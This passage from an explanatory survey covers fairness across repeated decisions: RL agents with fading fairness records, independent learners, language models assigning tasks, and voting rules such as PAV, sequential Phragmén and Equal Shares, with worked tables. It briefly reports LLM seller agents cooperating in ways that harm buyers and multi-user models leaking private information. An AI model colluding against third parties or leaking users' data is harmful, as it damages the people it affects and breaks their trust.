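In the second simulation, a bank lends to four applicants in two groups over 40 steps. Each applies with probability 0.9 at every step. An applicant's credit score is their probability of repaying, which starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. It rises by 0.1 when they repay a loan and falls by 0.1 when they default. The bank must make a profit of at least 10 percent. Its fairness reward at each step is the negative of the difference between the total number of loans each group has received so far.

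This score depends only on the difference between the groups, so FairQCM stored only differences. It again came first, and the recurrent network again beat some of the explicit designs. Every method met the profit target. FairQCM kept its advantage when credit scores changed by random amounts.

These results are promising, but the comparison wasn't quite even. In the doughnut shop, FairQCM could store 16 times as many experiences as the agents with explicit records and learned from batches 32 times as large. It needs some of that space for imagined experiences, but the larger batches may have helped on their own. The shop is also simple enough that a hand-written turn-taking rule is optimal, which makes a learning agent unnecessary there.

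The bank's score has a different weakness, because it counts loans whether or not they help the borrower. An applicant in group A defaults on the first loan half the time, and each default makes later defaults more likely. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) instead compares how much each group's qualifications are expected to improve, and balances this against fairness in individual decisions. A lender that cares about its customers' futures needs a status that measures this kind of improvement.

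### Letting old treatment fade

Both simulations were short. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh of Washington University in St Louis studied agents that run for up to 10,000 steps, where running totals make learning harder.

If nobody can gain more than 1 per step, a person's undiscounted total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Past discounting multiplies the old total by a factor γₚ at each step, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γₚ). With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 however long the agent runs. At the same precision, the undiscounted total has about 100 times as many possible values for each person, and the number of possible combinations of people's totals multiplies with every extra person.

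A plain average doesn't solve the problem, because the agent needs the number of steps so far to update it, and that number also grows without limit. Each new step also changes the average less. After 10,000 steps, a single decision moves it by at most 1/10,000, so the agent gets almost no signal about whether it acted fairly. A discounted average avoids this shrinking effect because the newest step always has a weight of at least 1 − γₚ.

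The factor determines how far back the record reaches:

| Factor | Steps until a reward has half its original weight | Approximate number of steps the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten people competing for two items per step. An item's value to a person changes randomly at each step, between 0 and 1 for eight of them and between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged people, so an agent that maximizes only total value gives those two the items almost every time. Most of the agent's reward came from changes in a fairness score, which was either the lowest of the ten people's records or the logarithm of their product. The researchers ran each version ten times with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and scored every version on the true totals, so that forgetting part of the record couldn't inflate a version's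 score.

Agents with no record produced high inequality at every episode length. Agents with full totals did well in episodes of up to 500 steps but got worse as episodes grew longer, and at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no record. Agents with fading records kept inequality low even at 10,000 steps. A factor of 0.9 was enough when the score was the product, but the agent needed 0.99 when the score was the minimum, which gives a sparser signal because it changes only when the worst-off person receives something.

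Full totals failed partly because training time was limited. Every version was trained for one million steps, which allows 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh note that in some cases the weaker methods seemed to be catching up by the end. The experiment is good evidence that full totals make learning slow, but it doesn't show that they make it impossible. A hand-written rule that serves whoever has the lowest total avoids this problem because it needs no training.

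Storing the differences between how many doughnuts people have received might also help. If an agent keeps everyone within five doughnuts of each other, no stored number ever exceeds five, and the record still includes every imbalance. But an agent early in training may let the differences grow very large.

A third option is to measure fairness over a fixed window of recent decisions, as *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* does. FAReL needs the window because some of its measures compare every pair of people the agent has met, and 1,000 job applicants already make 499,500 pairs. In simulations of hiring and fraud detection, its agents learned fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. The drawback of a window is that a bad decision counts in full until it drops out, and then not at all.

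### Whether forgetting is fair

Kumar and Yeoh defend fading partly by citing evidence that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. They also argue that a perfect memory can overcompensate newcomers, as with the fourth child, who got eight doughnuts in a row. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps before Bob joins.

A simple version shows how much difference the factor makes. Alice receives one item per step while she is alone. After Bob joins, each item goes to whoever has the lower record:

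| Factor | Items in a row for Bob after Alice's 10 steps alone | After 100 steps alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full totals) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 49 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 7 |

The smaller numbers seem reasonable if Bob arrived late. But he would get the same compensation if he had been there from the start and the agent had ignored him, because the two records would be the same. With a factor of 0.9, someone who lost out 100 times in a row gets seven items before the agent treats the two people as equals. The number is still seven after 1,000 losses, because the record has an upper limit.

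Fading treats late arrivals and neglected stakeholders alike. Builders can handle late arrivals better by starting each newcomer at the group's average and keeping full totals for everyone from then on. The psychological argument for fading is that people often forgive old wrongs, but that doesn't mean an agent should do so on their behalf. Kumar and Yeoh themselves consider full recall especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where addressing historical disparities is crucial.

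Fading is easiest to justify when the stakes are small and nobody falls far behind. If the stakes are higher but training still requires fading, the builder can keep the full totals outside the agent and correct large shortfalls separately.

### When every agent learns for itself

In the work described so far, one agent decides for everyone. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies two to ten agents that learn independently while competing for the same prize. In each episode, an agent that arrives alone wins the whole prize. If several arrive together, they get smaller shares, and if all the agents arrive together, they get nothing. The group would do best by taking turns.

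They compared Q-learning agents with agents that acted at random. In the table, 1 means perfectly equal total rewards or perfect rotation:

| Agents | Equality of totals, learned | Equality of totals, random | Turn-taking, learned | Turn-taking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

With three or more agents, the learners ended up with similar totals but took turns much worse than chance. With two agents, one monopolized the prize. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that the agents win occasionally while they are still exploring, never learn to take turns, and then settle into habits that serve the group badly. Giving each agent a little memory, by showing it who had won the previous episode, didn't help. The learners were deliberately simple, and the researchers leave open whether joint training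 or an explicit fairness goal would do better.

Shared information can make separate agents behave too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes language-model agents choosing between two services. In one case, nine agents remained, and the services could complete eight jobs in total if the agents split up well. After learning that service A had completed a job, each agent could respond by choosing A. If all nine did, service B went unused and only six jobs were completed. The agents had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so they had no way to know which of them should choose B. A single agent that assigned all the jobs would not have this problem.

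Language-model agents sometimes cooperate well. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents told to maximise their own utility over several rounds tended to maximise the group's total instead, provided they knew that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. They often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning. In one game, a market where the agents' production affected the price, this kind of cooperation among sellers can harm buyers.

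### Language models that allocate work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models could balance how they treated people without special training, given a good record of their past decisions and clear instructions. Each model acted as the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks to 12 workers, which were smaller language models, over about 100 rounds. Workers earned a commission for every task they received, even if they failed at it. The mayor was told to allocate work fairly and efficiently, and after each round it received every worker's task count and results, along with a measure of inequality.

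The researchers also tried some simple rules. Fairness here is 1 minus the Gini index of the task counts, efficiency is successful tasks relative to cost, and the overall score combines the two by multiplication:

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: among the highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
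| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models spread the work less evenly than random choice did, and 15 of them also had a lower overall score than random choice. The rule of picking whoever had the fewest tasks scored higher overall than every model. So did the second rule, which someone who cares more about efficiency could reasonably prefer.

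The models were given the task counts, so lack of information doesn't explain these results. Part of the problem was that some models relied heavily on the initial profiles of the workers' abilities. Grok 4's allocation correlated at 0.88 with those profiles but only 0.26 with the workers' actual returns.

When Shi and colleagues used the instructions to threaten penalties for inequality or promise rewards for equal treatment, fairness rose by an average of 0.08 across the ten models they tested this way. Appeals to fairness as a value raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, which raised its fairness from 0.48 to 0.70 but lowered its efficiency from 72 to 53. Limiting the models to brief reasoning made most of them less fair.

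These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. In the token-budget tests by Paliskara and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 spread results across users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. But each test covered a single night, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would make up for users' losses from the week before. The clinic tests also suggest that models can still fail to act on information they have. Some urgent patients' details came in over several calls, and in 80 percent of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book these patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

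For now, it seems safer to have ordinary software keep the counts and decide whose turn it is than to leave the balancing to the language model's judgement. The model can still interpret requests and carry out the decision. This also keeps the full record of who got what outside the conversation, which is sensible because Yang and colleagues found that models serving several users begin to leak private information as the number of rounds increases.

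## Voting rules that keep a record of past decisions

Software that keeps the counts still needs a rule for turning them into decisions. Training an agent requires a reward for every outcome, but often nobody can supply those rewards. The three friends, for example, may only be able to say which restaurants they would accept this Friday. Voting rules can use these approvals, and some give more weight to certain people's approvals based on the record of earlier rounds.

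Researchers call voting with a record of past decisions temporal voting or perpetual voting. In each round, every stakeholder (or voter) approves any number of the available options, and the rule picks one winner for everybody. Options and approvals can change from round to round, and a voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which they approved the winner. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, proposed a single framework for such problems because earlier papers had modelled them so differently that their results were hard to compare. Allocating items that each go to one recipient, such as doughnuts or vaccines, is a separate problem, and *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) notes that researchers typically use fundamentally different notions of fairness for it.

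### A rule to work by hand

Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, compared eight rules, one of which was ordinary approval voting with no memory. The easiest to work by hand is Perpetual PAV. Each voter's weight is 1 divided by (1 + the number of past winners they approved), and the option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. If ties go to the majority, the three friends' first six dinners go like this:

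| Dinner | Weight of each friend who likes X | Weight of the friend who likes Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | X |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X (tie) |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | Y |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | X |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | X (tie) |
| 6 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | Y |

This rule gives the same sequence as the rota, XXYXXY, but unlike the rota, it makes up for missed turns. If the Y restaurant is closed on the third Friday, the rule selects Y for the fourth and sixth dinners instead.

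The rule has a serious flaw. Suppose the friends start with twelve dinners that all three like. Each friend now has a weight of 1/13, and X wins fourteen times in a row before Y does. This breaks Lackner's requirement about unanimous decisions, which is meant to stop whoever sets the agenda from changing the results by adding uncontroversial items. He also checked whether each rule is proportional in the simplest case, where each voter always wants the same single option, and whether it limits how long a voter can go without a win.

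| Rule | How a voter's weight works | Proportional in the simplest case | Unaffected by unanimous decisions | Limits dry spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual PAV | 1 / (1 + satisfaction) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Rises by 1 after each loss, returns to 1 after a win | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Quota | Quota minus satisfaction, but never below 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Rises by 1 every round, and the winner's supporters share a charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

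Lackner recommended the last two rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus. Perpetual Quota uses the quota described earlier, which adds up the share of the group that could agree with the voter in each round. For the three friends, it also produces XXYXXY. In Perpetual Consensus, the charge equals the number of voters, and anyone whose weight has fallen to zero or below has no say until it rises above zero. This rule gives the friends XYXXYX. But its limit on dry spells is loose, at (n² + 3n)/4 rounds for n voters. For a group of 20, that is 115 rounds, compared with 38 for Perpetual Reset.

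Lackner also simulated 10,000 groups of 20 voters. Each group was split into camps of 6 and 14 and made 20 decisions. Perpetual Quota did well at getting voters to their quotas and at spreading influence evenly, while Perpetual PAV spread influence less evenly. A lottery that let voters choose in random order did worse than most of the rules that track past decisions, perhaps because 20 decisions are too few for luck to even out.

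No rule can always give every individual their quota. Suppose eight voters face three yes-or-no decisions, and each voter has a different sequence of answers. Whatever the group decides, one voter disagrees every time. That voter's quota is 1.5, since half the group agrees with them in each round, but their satisfaction is 0. Later work has therefore looked for guarantees for groups of voters who agree with each other.

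### What a group can claim

A group *agrees* in a round if there is an option that all its members approve. If the group makes up a share b of the voters and agrees in k rounds, its claim is b × k rounds, rounded down. A quarter of the voters who agree in 12 rounds can therefore claim 3. Three conditions, in increasing order of strength, define what it means to honour such claims:

- **Justified representation (JR):** if the claim is at least 1, some member of the group approves at least one winner.
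- **Proportional justified representation (PJR):** the number of rounds in which at least one member approves the winner is no lower than the claim.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR):** there is a single member who approves at least as many winners as the group can claim.

Each condition also has a weak version that protects only groups that agree in every round. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because the conditions cover every possible set of voters. Winners from any round can satisfy a group's claim, including rounds where the group disagrees.

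For six dinners, PJR entitles the friend who likes Y to 2 and the other two friends together to 4. If no restaurant suits everyone, this fixes the split and leaves only the order open. Over twelve dinners the split is 8 to 4, which also maximizes Nash welfare.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) gives an example of how PJR can be satisfied while doing little for individual voters. Four voters make eight decisions. Voters 1 and 2 both approve option a every time, but voter 1 also approves b and voter 2 also approves c. Because they are half the voters, they can claim four rounds. PJR is satisfied if b wins two rounds and c wins two, even though voters 1 and 2 each approve only two winners. EJR rules this out by requiring that one of them approve at least four.

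*Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) shows that no voting rule can guarantee one round in three to every group that contains a third of the voters and agrees at least once. This is a reason for a group's claim to shrink when its members agree less often. Suppose there are six voters and three rounds. In the first round, every pair of voters has an option that only those two approve. In the other two rounds, each voter approves only an option of their own. The first round's winner can satisfy at most two voters, and each later winner at most one, so at least two voters get nothing. Those two are a third of the voters and agreed in the first round, so the guarantee would have entitled them to a win.

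### Sharing out the load

The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed a voting method for parliamentary elections in 1894. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, adapted it to repeated decisions. Every voter starts with a load of 0, and each decision adds a total load of 1, which falls on voters who approve the winner. In each round, the rule takes these steps:

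1. For each option, it spreads a load of 1 over the option's supporters so that the highest resulting load among those who take a share is as low as possible. A supporter who already has a heavy load may get no share.
2. It picks the option for which this highest load is lowest.
3. It updates the loads of the voters who took a share.

| Dinner | Loads before (X, X, Y) | Highest load if X wins | Highest load if Y wins | Winner |
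|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | X |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1 | X (tie) |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 3/2 | 1 | Y |

After the third dinner everyone has a load of 1, so the pattern repeats.

Chandak and colleagues proved that this rule, sequential Phragmén, always satisfies PJR. For example, suppose 25 of 100 voters agree in 12 rounds, so they can claim 3 wins, but they have had at most 2. Their loads add up to at most 2. If their common option won now, the total would be at most 3, or 0.12 each if they shared it equally. Whenever another option beats it, that option's supporters must end up with loads of at most 0.12. The other 75 voters can take on only 75 × 0.12 = 9 units of load, so they can win at most 9 of the 12 rounds without the group, which leaves at least 3 for the group.

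Sequential Phragmén is an *online* rule, so it uses only past and present votes. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) describes such a rule as deciding each round as though it were the last. Its guarantee therefore holds after every round, which is useful if nobody knows how long the group will stay together.

But it fails even the weak form of EJR. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters who have the same preferences in ten rounds:

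| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 3 | a and b |
| 4 | a and c |
| 2 | b and c |
| 1 | b |

The rule alternates between a and b over ten decisions. Six voters agree on c every time, so at least one of them should like six or more of the winners, but each likes only five. The first three voters like all ten.

### Giving everyone a budget

With n voters and T rounds, the Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a budget of 1 and charges n/T for each decision. For each option, the rule finds the lowest cap on individual payments at which the option's supporters can cover the price. Supporters with less than the cap would pay whatever they have left. The option with the lowest cap wins, and only its supporters pay.

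For three friends and six dinners, each decision costs 0.5. A dinner at X costs each of its two supporters 0.25, and one at Y costs its only supporter 0.5. X is cheaper per person, so it wins until its supporters run out of money after four dinners. The third friend then pays for the last two. The resulting sequence, XXXXYY, has the right number of dinners at Y but puts them all at the end. A scheme that multiplies everyone's counts after the third dinner would give this sequence a score of zero, because the third friend's count would still be zero.

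Equal Shares is *semi-online*, meaning it needs the number of rounds in advance but not anyone's future preferences. In return, it satisfies weak EJR, which sequential Phragmén does not. However, it can fail groups that agree only early on. Under PJR, if the third friend moves away after three dinners, they have a claim to one of the three. Equal Shares has booked X every time, while sequential Phragmén books Y at the third.

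The same thing can happen when nobody leaves. Suppose eight voters make 16 decisions, and five of them always want b. The other three agree on a for the first ten rounds and then want different things. The five win all of the first ten rounds, each paying 0.1 per round. The other three still have their full budgets, but they no longer agree, so each can buy only two decisions alone. EJR requires at least one of them to like three or more winners.

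The rule can also stop early, when nobody who still has money supports an option they can afford. A builder then needs a fallback, such as sequential Phragmén, for the remaining rounds. If the rule doesn't stop early, its result satisfies PJR.

### Deciding every round together

An *offline* rule sees all preferences for all rounds before it decides anything. Proportional approval voting (PAV) is the best known. A voter who approves U of the winners contributes

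1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/U

to the score, and PAV picks the sequence with the highest total. For six dinners, the totals are 5.57 with one dinner at Y, 5.67 with two and 5.5 with three, so it chooses two. It is indifferent to their order.

PAV satisfies EJR, and its outcomes can't be changed to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares lack this second property because they make each decision without information about how people will vote in later rounds. Suppose there are seven voters and seven rounds. Five voters always agree on b, while the other two agree on a in the first two rounds and never afterwards. Both rules choose b in the first five rounds and then give each of the two voters one win. Choosing a in the first two rounds and b in the other five would have given those two voters two wins each and left everyone else with the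 same five.

Finding the best sequence under PAV can take a very long time when there are many voters and rounds. A faster version starts from any sequence and changes one decision at a time until no change raises the score by at least n/T². Chandak and colleagues proved that this version still satisfies EJR.

| Rule | What it needs to know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
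| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Number of rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAV | All preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Elkind and colleagues proved that no semi-online rule can always satisfy EJR, because such a rule must choose early winners before anyone can tell which groups will agree later. Whether an online rule can achieve weak EJR is harder to determine. Chandak and colleagues showed that finding such a rule would also settle a major open problem about electing committees.

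Elkind and colleagues offer another useful method for groups that can plan ahead. Given a minimum satisfaction for each voter, it checks whether any sequence of decisions that satisfies extended justified representation (EJR) meets all the minimums. If so, it finds the one with the most total approvals. The method is practical only when there are few voters, but many of the groups that would share an assistant are small.

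Lackner's two recommended rules satisfy none of the four conditions in the table. Perpetual PAV, which makes PAV's choice one round at a time, fails even weak PJR. For an assistant that has to book a restaurant tonight, sequential Phragmén is the safest of the rules covered here, since it needs no forecast and has a proven guarantee. Like the other rules, it gives voters a reason to hide their support for an option that will win anyway.

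### Simulated voters and real elections

Guarantees describe the worst case, so Chandak and colleagues also tested the rules in simulations of more typical cases. Each simulation had 20 or 50 voters making 50 decisions, with 20 or 40 options per decision. Voters and options were points on a plane, and voters approved the options nearest to them. The researchers tried four ways of dividing the voters into camps and ran 1,000 trials for each setting.

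Approval voting without memory had the highest average satisfaction because it always picks the most popular option. But in two of the four arrangements, voters at the 25th percentile of satisfaction approved almost none of the decisions. The rules with memory satisfied these voters much more and gave more equal results overall. Among them, PAV usually had the highest average satisfaction, followed by sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, though the differences between adjacent rules were small. When two camps of similar size had similar preferences, Lackner's two rules gave the most equal results. Taking turns, with each voter in order choosing an option they approved, had the lowest average satisfaction in every setting because the choice didn't depend on whether anyone else liked it.

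Chandak and colleagues also tested the rules on US general elections, where one ballot covers many offices and local questions. They used anonymised ballots from 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, averaging 32 issues and 1,682 voters each, and from 169 districts in 14 Colorado counties, and treated each issue as a round. All the other rules produced more equal outcomes than giving every issue to the option with the most votes, and were better for voters near the bottom. With PAV, the loss in average satisfaction was almost negligible.

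This encouraging result suggests that fairness over many decisions can require little sacrifice when voters' views overlap. It doesn't predict how elections would go under such a rule, because voters had filled in their ballots for the existing system, usually choosing one option per issue. Chandak and colleagues call for much more analysis before anyone draws political conclusions. PAV also needs all the ballots at once, which are available in an election but not to a booking assistant.

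### Moral dilemmas and the majority

A third test is more directly relevant to AI. The Moral Machine is a website that shows people a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used its data, about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people, to build models of what individuals would choose. It then averaged the models' parameters to produce a single model that would decide for everyone.

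Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this averaging does to a minority. Like Baharav and colleagues, they treated each group's weights as a direction. Their model has two groups, and they counted only the cases where the groups disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its share of these cases, and the shortfall grows with the distance between the groups. For a minority of one third, their formula gives:

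| Angle between the groups' directions | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 32% |
| 120° | 25% |
| 150° | 16% |
| 170° | 6% |

Averaging protects a minority least when it differs most from the majority. The outcome is even worse if both groups exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them, because the majority then wins every disputed case whenever the groups' strategies settle into a stable pattern. Feffer and colleagues point out that following a randomly chosen person would be proportional and would give nobody a reason to lie, but the result would depend heavily on chance.

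Chandak and colleagues kept the models separate and let them vote. Each person had answered only about 13 dilemmas, too few to train an accurate individual model, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries. They then generated 100 rounds with 100 options each, and in each round every country's model approved its favourite. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 answers from each country.

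The combined model, trained on equal amounts of data from every country, made the same choice as a simple vote count in 84 percent of rounds. The five rules that aim for proportionality gave much more equal results and served the less satisfied countries better. The researchers chose options on which the countries disagreed, because the models mostly agreed on random options, which left little to balance. The voters were predictions of what people in a country would choose, and a country's model can hide minority views within that country. Even so, the test shows that training a model on equal amounts of data doesn't ensure that its decisions are balanced.

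### Ranking the options

With approval ballots, voters sort options into acceptable and unacceptable, but training data for language models often comes as rankings. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, give the example of annotators who rank several responses to each prompt, with one response selected as a target for further training. Half of the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the response with the most first places wins each time, the model learns only the first group's preference for concise responses.

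Applying the representation conditions requires deciding how far down a ranking an option still counts as acceptable. Counting only first choices ignores compromises, but a second choice may be nearly as good as the first for one annotator and useless to another. Hazon and colleagues therefore asked for sequences that are fair at every cutoff.

Extended justified representation (EJR) is always achievable with approval ballots. With ranked ballots, it can be impossible to satisfy EJR for every number of top choices that might count as approved, even with two voters and three options. Suppose that in every round, voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, each voter can claim half the rounds, so a and c must each win at some point. If the top two choices count, both voters approve b in every round, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve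 all the winners. Neither does, because voter 1 doesn't approve c and voter 2 doesn't approve a.

PJR survives in some cases. The table shows what a rule needs to know in order to guarantee it:

| Where the line falls | Groups that agree in some rounds | Groups that agree in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank for all voters and rounds | All preferences | Number of rounds |
| Same rank for all voters, but it can change each round | Impossible | Number of rounds |
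| Different for each voter and round | Impossible | Impossible |

Even in the bottom row, a builder can get close to PJR by letting voters take turns in a fixed order, each choosing the winner for that round. If dividing T rounds by n voters leaves a remainder of s, no group falls short of its claim by more than s(n − s)/n rounds, rounded down. Hazon and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall, even when the future is fully known. With 10 annotators and 104 prompts, the shortfall is at most 2. With 1,000 annotators and 500 prompts, it can reach 250 because half of the annotators never get a turn. The rule suits small groups with long sequences, but Chandak and colleagues' simulations are a reminder that turn-taking can pass over options that many people like.

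The impossibility also depends on how many different first choices voters have in each round. If there are at most three, as with the concise, detailed and cautious responses, a semi-online rule can satisfy PJR exactly, wherever the line falls for each voter, but with four this may be impossible.

### What proportionality costs

Giving a minority its share means sometimes passing over the most popular option. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) measures the resulting loss of approvals as the highest possible number of approvals divided by the highest number that a fair sequence can reach. The loss is modest for the three friends. Twelve dinners at X produce 24 approvals and an 8 to 4 split produces 20, so the ratio is 1.2.

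In the worst case it is much larger. If there are as many voters as rounds, the ratio can be at least half the square root of that number, or 5 for 100 voters and 100 rounds. Teh's proof combines a small group that shares a favourite with many voters who each like something nobody else does. Suppose 10 of 100 voters share a favourite and the other 90 have nothing in common:

| Rounds | Most approvals possible | Most with JR | Most with PJR |
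|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |

Under JR, each of the 90 can claim only one win however long the sequence is, so the loss from requiring JR fades as rounds accumulate. Teh proved that this holds in general. If there are at least as many rounds as voters, and every voter approves at least one option in each round, the ratio for JR never exceeds T/(T − n + 2√n − 1). Under PJR, the number of wins voters can claim grows with the number of rounds, and the loss can persist.

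These ratios need careful interpretation. In the example, the sequence with the most approvals gives 90 percent of the voters nothing, so few people would regard the difference as a waste. The total is low mainly because the voters have little in common. The US election data, where PAV hardly reduced total approvals, may be a better guide for groups whose views overlap.

A builder might want the fair sequence with the most approvals. Finding it is computationally hard in general, even if preferences never change. Teh gives exact methods for some easier cases, such as when there are only a few types of voter.

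### When one decision changes the next

All these rules assume that the winner of one round does not affect the options in the next. That is roughly true of Friday dinners, but when an agent acts in the world, its actions often change which options it has later.

Suppose the three friends ask their assistant to plan a holiday in six decisions. The first is whether to go to the coast or the mountains, and the other five are about hotels and activities at the chosen destination. Two friends want the coast, so it wins. The third dislikes all the hotels and activities there. Under sequential Phragmén, this friend's load stays at zero, which gives them the strongest say in every later round, but this has no effect because they approve none of the options.

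The representation conditions don't rule out this problem either. The third friend makes up a third of the group and had an option they liked in only one round, so their claim is a third of a round. That rounds down to zero, so even EJR is satisfied. Because claims depend on the options available, an agent that eliminates someone's good options also reduces what the conditions require it to give them.

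Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that decisions in many applications aren't fully separable, but point out that an online rule at least lets voters adjust their approvals to what the group has already decided. The third friend, for instance, could approve the hotel nearest to a hiking trail, but would still miss out on the mountains. Chandak and colleagues also mention an application in which several language models vote on each successive word or word fragment of a text. Each choice changes which continuations make sense, so a model that wins a fifth of the words may not have a fifth of the influence on what the text ends up saying.

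The rules also count every round equally, although choosing the destination matters more than choosing a restaurant. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the rules to weight issues by importance.

A builder can avoid part of the difficulty by grouping decisions that depend on each other into one package. The friends could vote on complete holidays and carry their loads over from one year to the next. The third friend would then get the mountains about one year in three. Packaging leaves far fewer rounds in which to balance, and someone has to design the packages without leaving out the ones a minority would like. When the effects of an action are too uncertain to package in advance, the agent has to plan ahead, and the builder again needs a score for whole trajectories.

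## When preferences are misreported or change

Voting rules with memory and scores for whole trajectories both depend on a record of who got what they wanted. The agent builds this record by comparing each decision with the preferences people reported. If someone lies, the record is wrong, and if someone's preferences change, it's no longer obvious what the record means.

### How hiding a preference pays

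Someone who is sure that an option they want will win can gain by not supporting it. They get the option anyway but look neglected on the record, so a rule that compensates neglected people gives them more weight later. Researchers call this free-riding.

Suppose A, B and C vote under Perpetual PAV, where a voter's weight is 1 divided by (1 + the number of winners they approved). All three want X in the first round, and each wants something different in the second. If everyone is honest, X wins, all the weights fall to 1/2, and the second round is a three-way tie. If C instead votes for something else in the first round, X still wins by two votes to one. A and B now have weights of 1/2, but C's is still 1, so C's choice wins the second round with 1 against 0.5 for each of the others.

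C can keep doing this. Over six rounds in which the three alternately agree and disagree, the results are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True wins if everyone is honest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| True wins if C hides every shared preference | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wins on the record if C does this | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C wins every disputed round, while the record shows perfect equality.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies two large families of rules. In one, which includes PAV, a voter's further wins can count for less than their first. In the other, a voter's satisfaction is weighted by their rank from least to most satisfied. The paper proves that free-riding can pay under every rule in both families except the one that simply maximises total approvals. This holds whether the group decides all the issues together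 or one at a time.

Allan Borodin and Tristan Lueger give similar examples for sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares in *Online Temporal Voting*. With three voters and four rounds, Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 1 and charges 3/4 per decision. If the voters agree on the first three decisions, each pays 1/4 for each decision and has 1/4 left. If they then want different things in the fourth round, none of them can afford the decision alone. A voter who feigns disagreement in the second and third rounds still has 3/4 and can buy the fourth decision.

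### When free-riding backfires

Extra weight can also hurt a free-rider. It may win them an early decision that changes everyone else's weights and costs them later ones. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and a rule that picks whichever option most raises the lowest satisfaction so far, with ties going to a. One voter truly wants b, a, b, b, b:

| This voter's ballots | Winners of the five decisions | True wins |
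|---|---|---|
| Honest | a, a, a, b, b | 3 |
| Claims to want b in the second decision | a, a, b, a, a | 2 |

The lie wins the voter the third decision but loses them the last two.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four options per issue. They tried every free-riding lie on a single issue and looked at those that changed the liar's total satisfaction. On average, 3.7 percent of these lies harmed the liar under a sequential version of PAV, compared with 17.2 percent under sequential leximin, which raises the lowest satisfaction first, then the second lowest, and so on.

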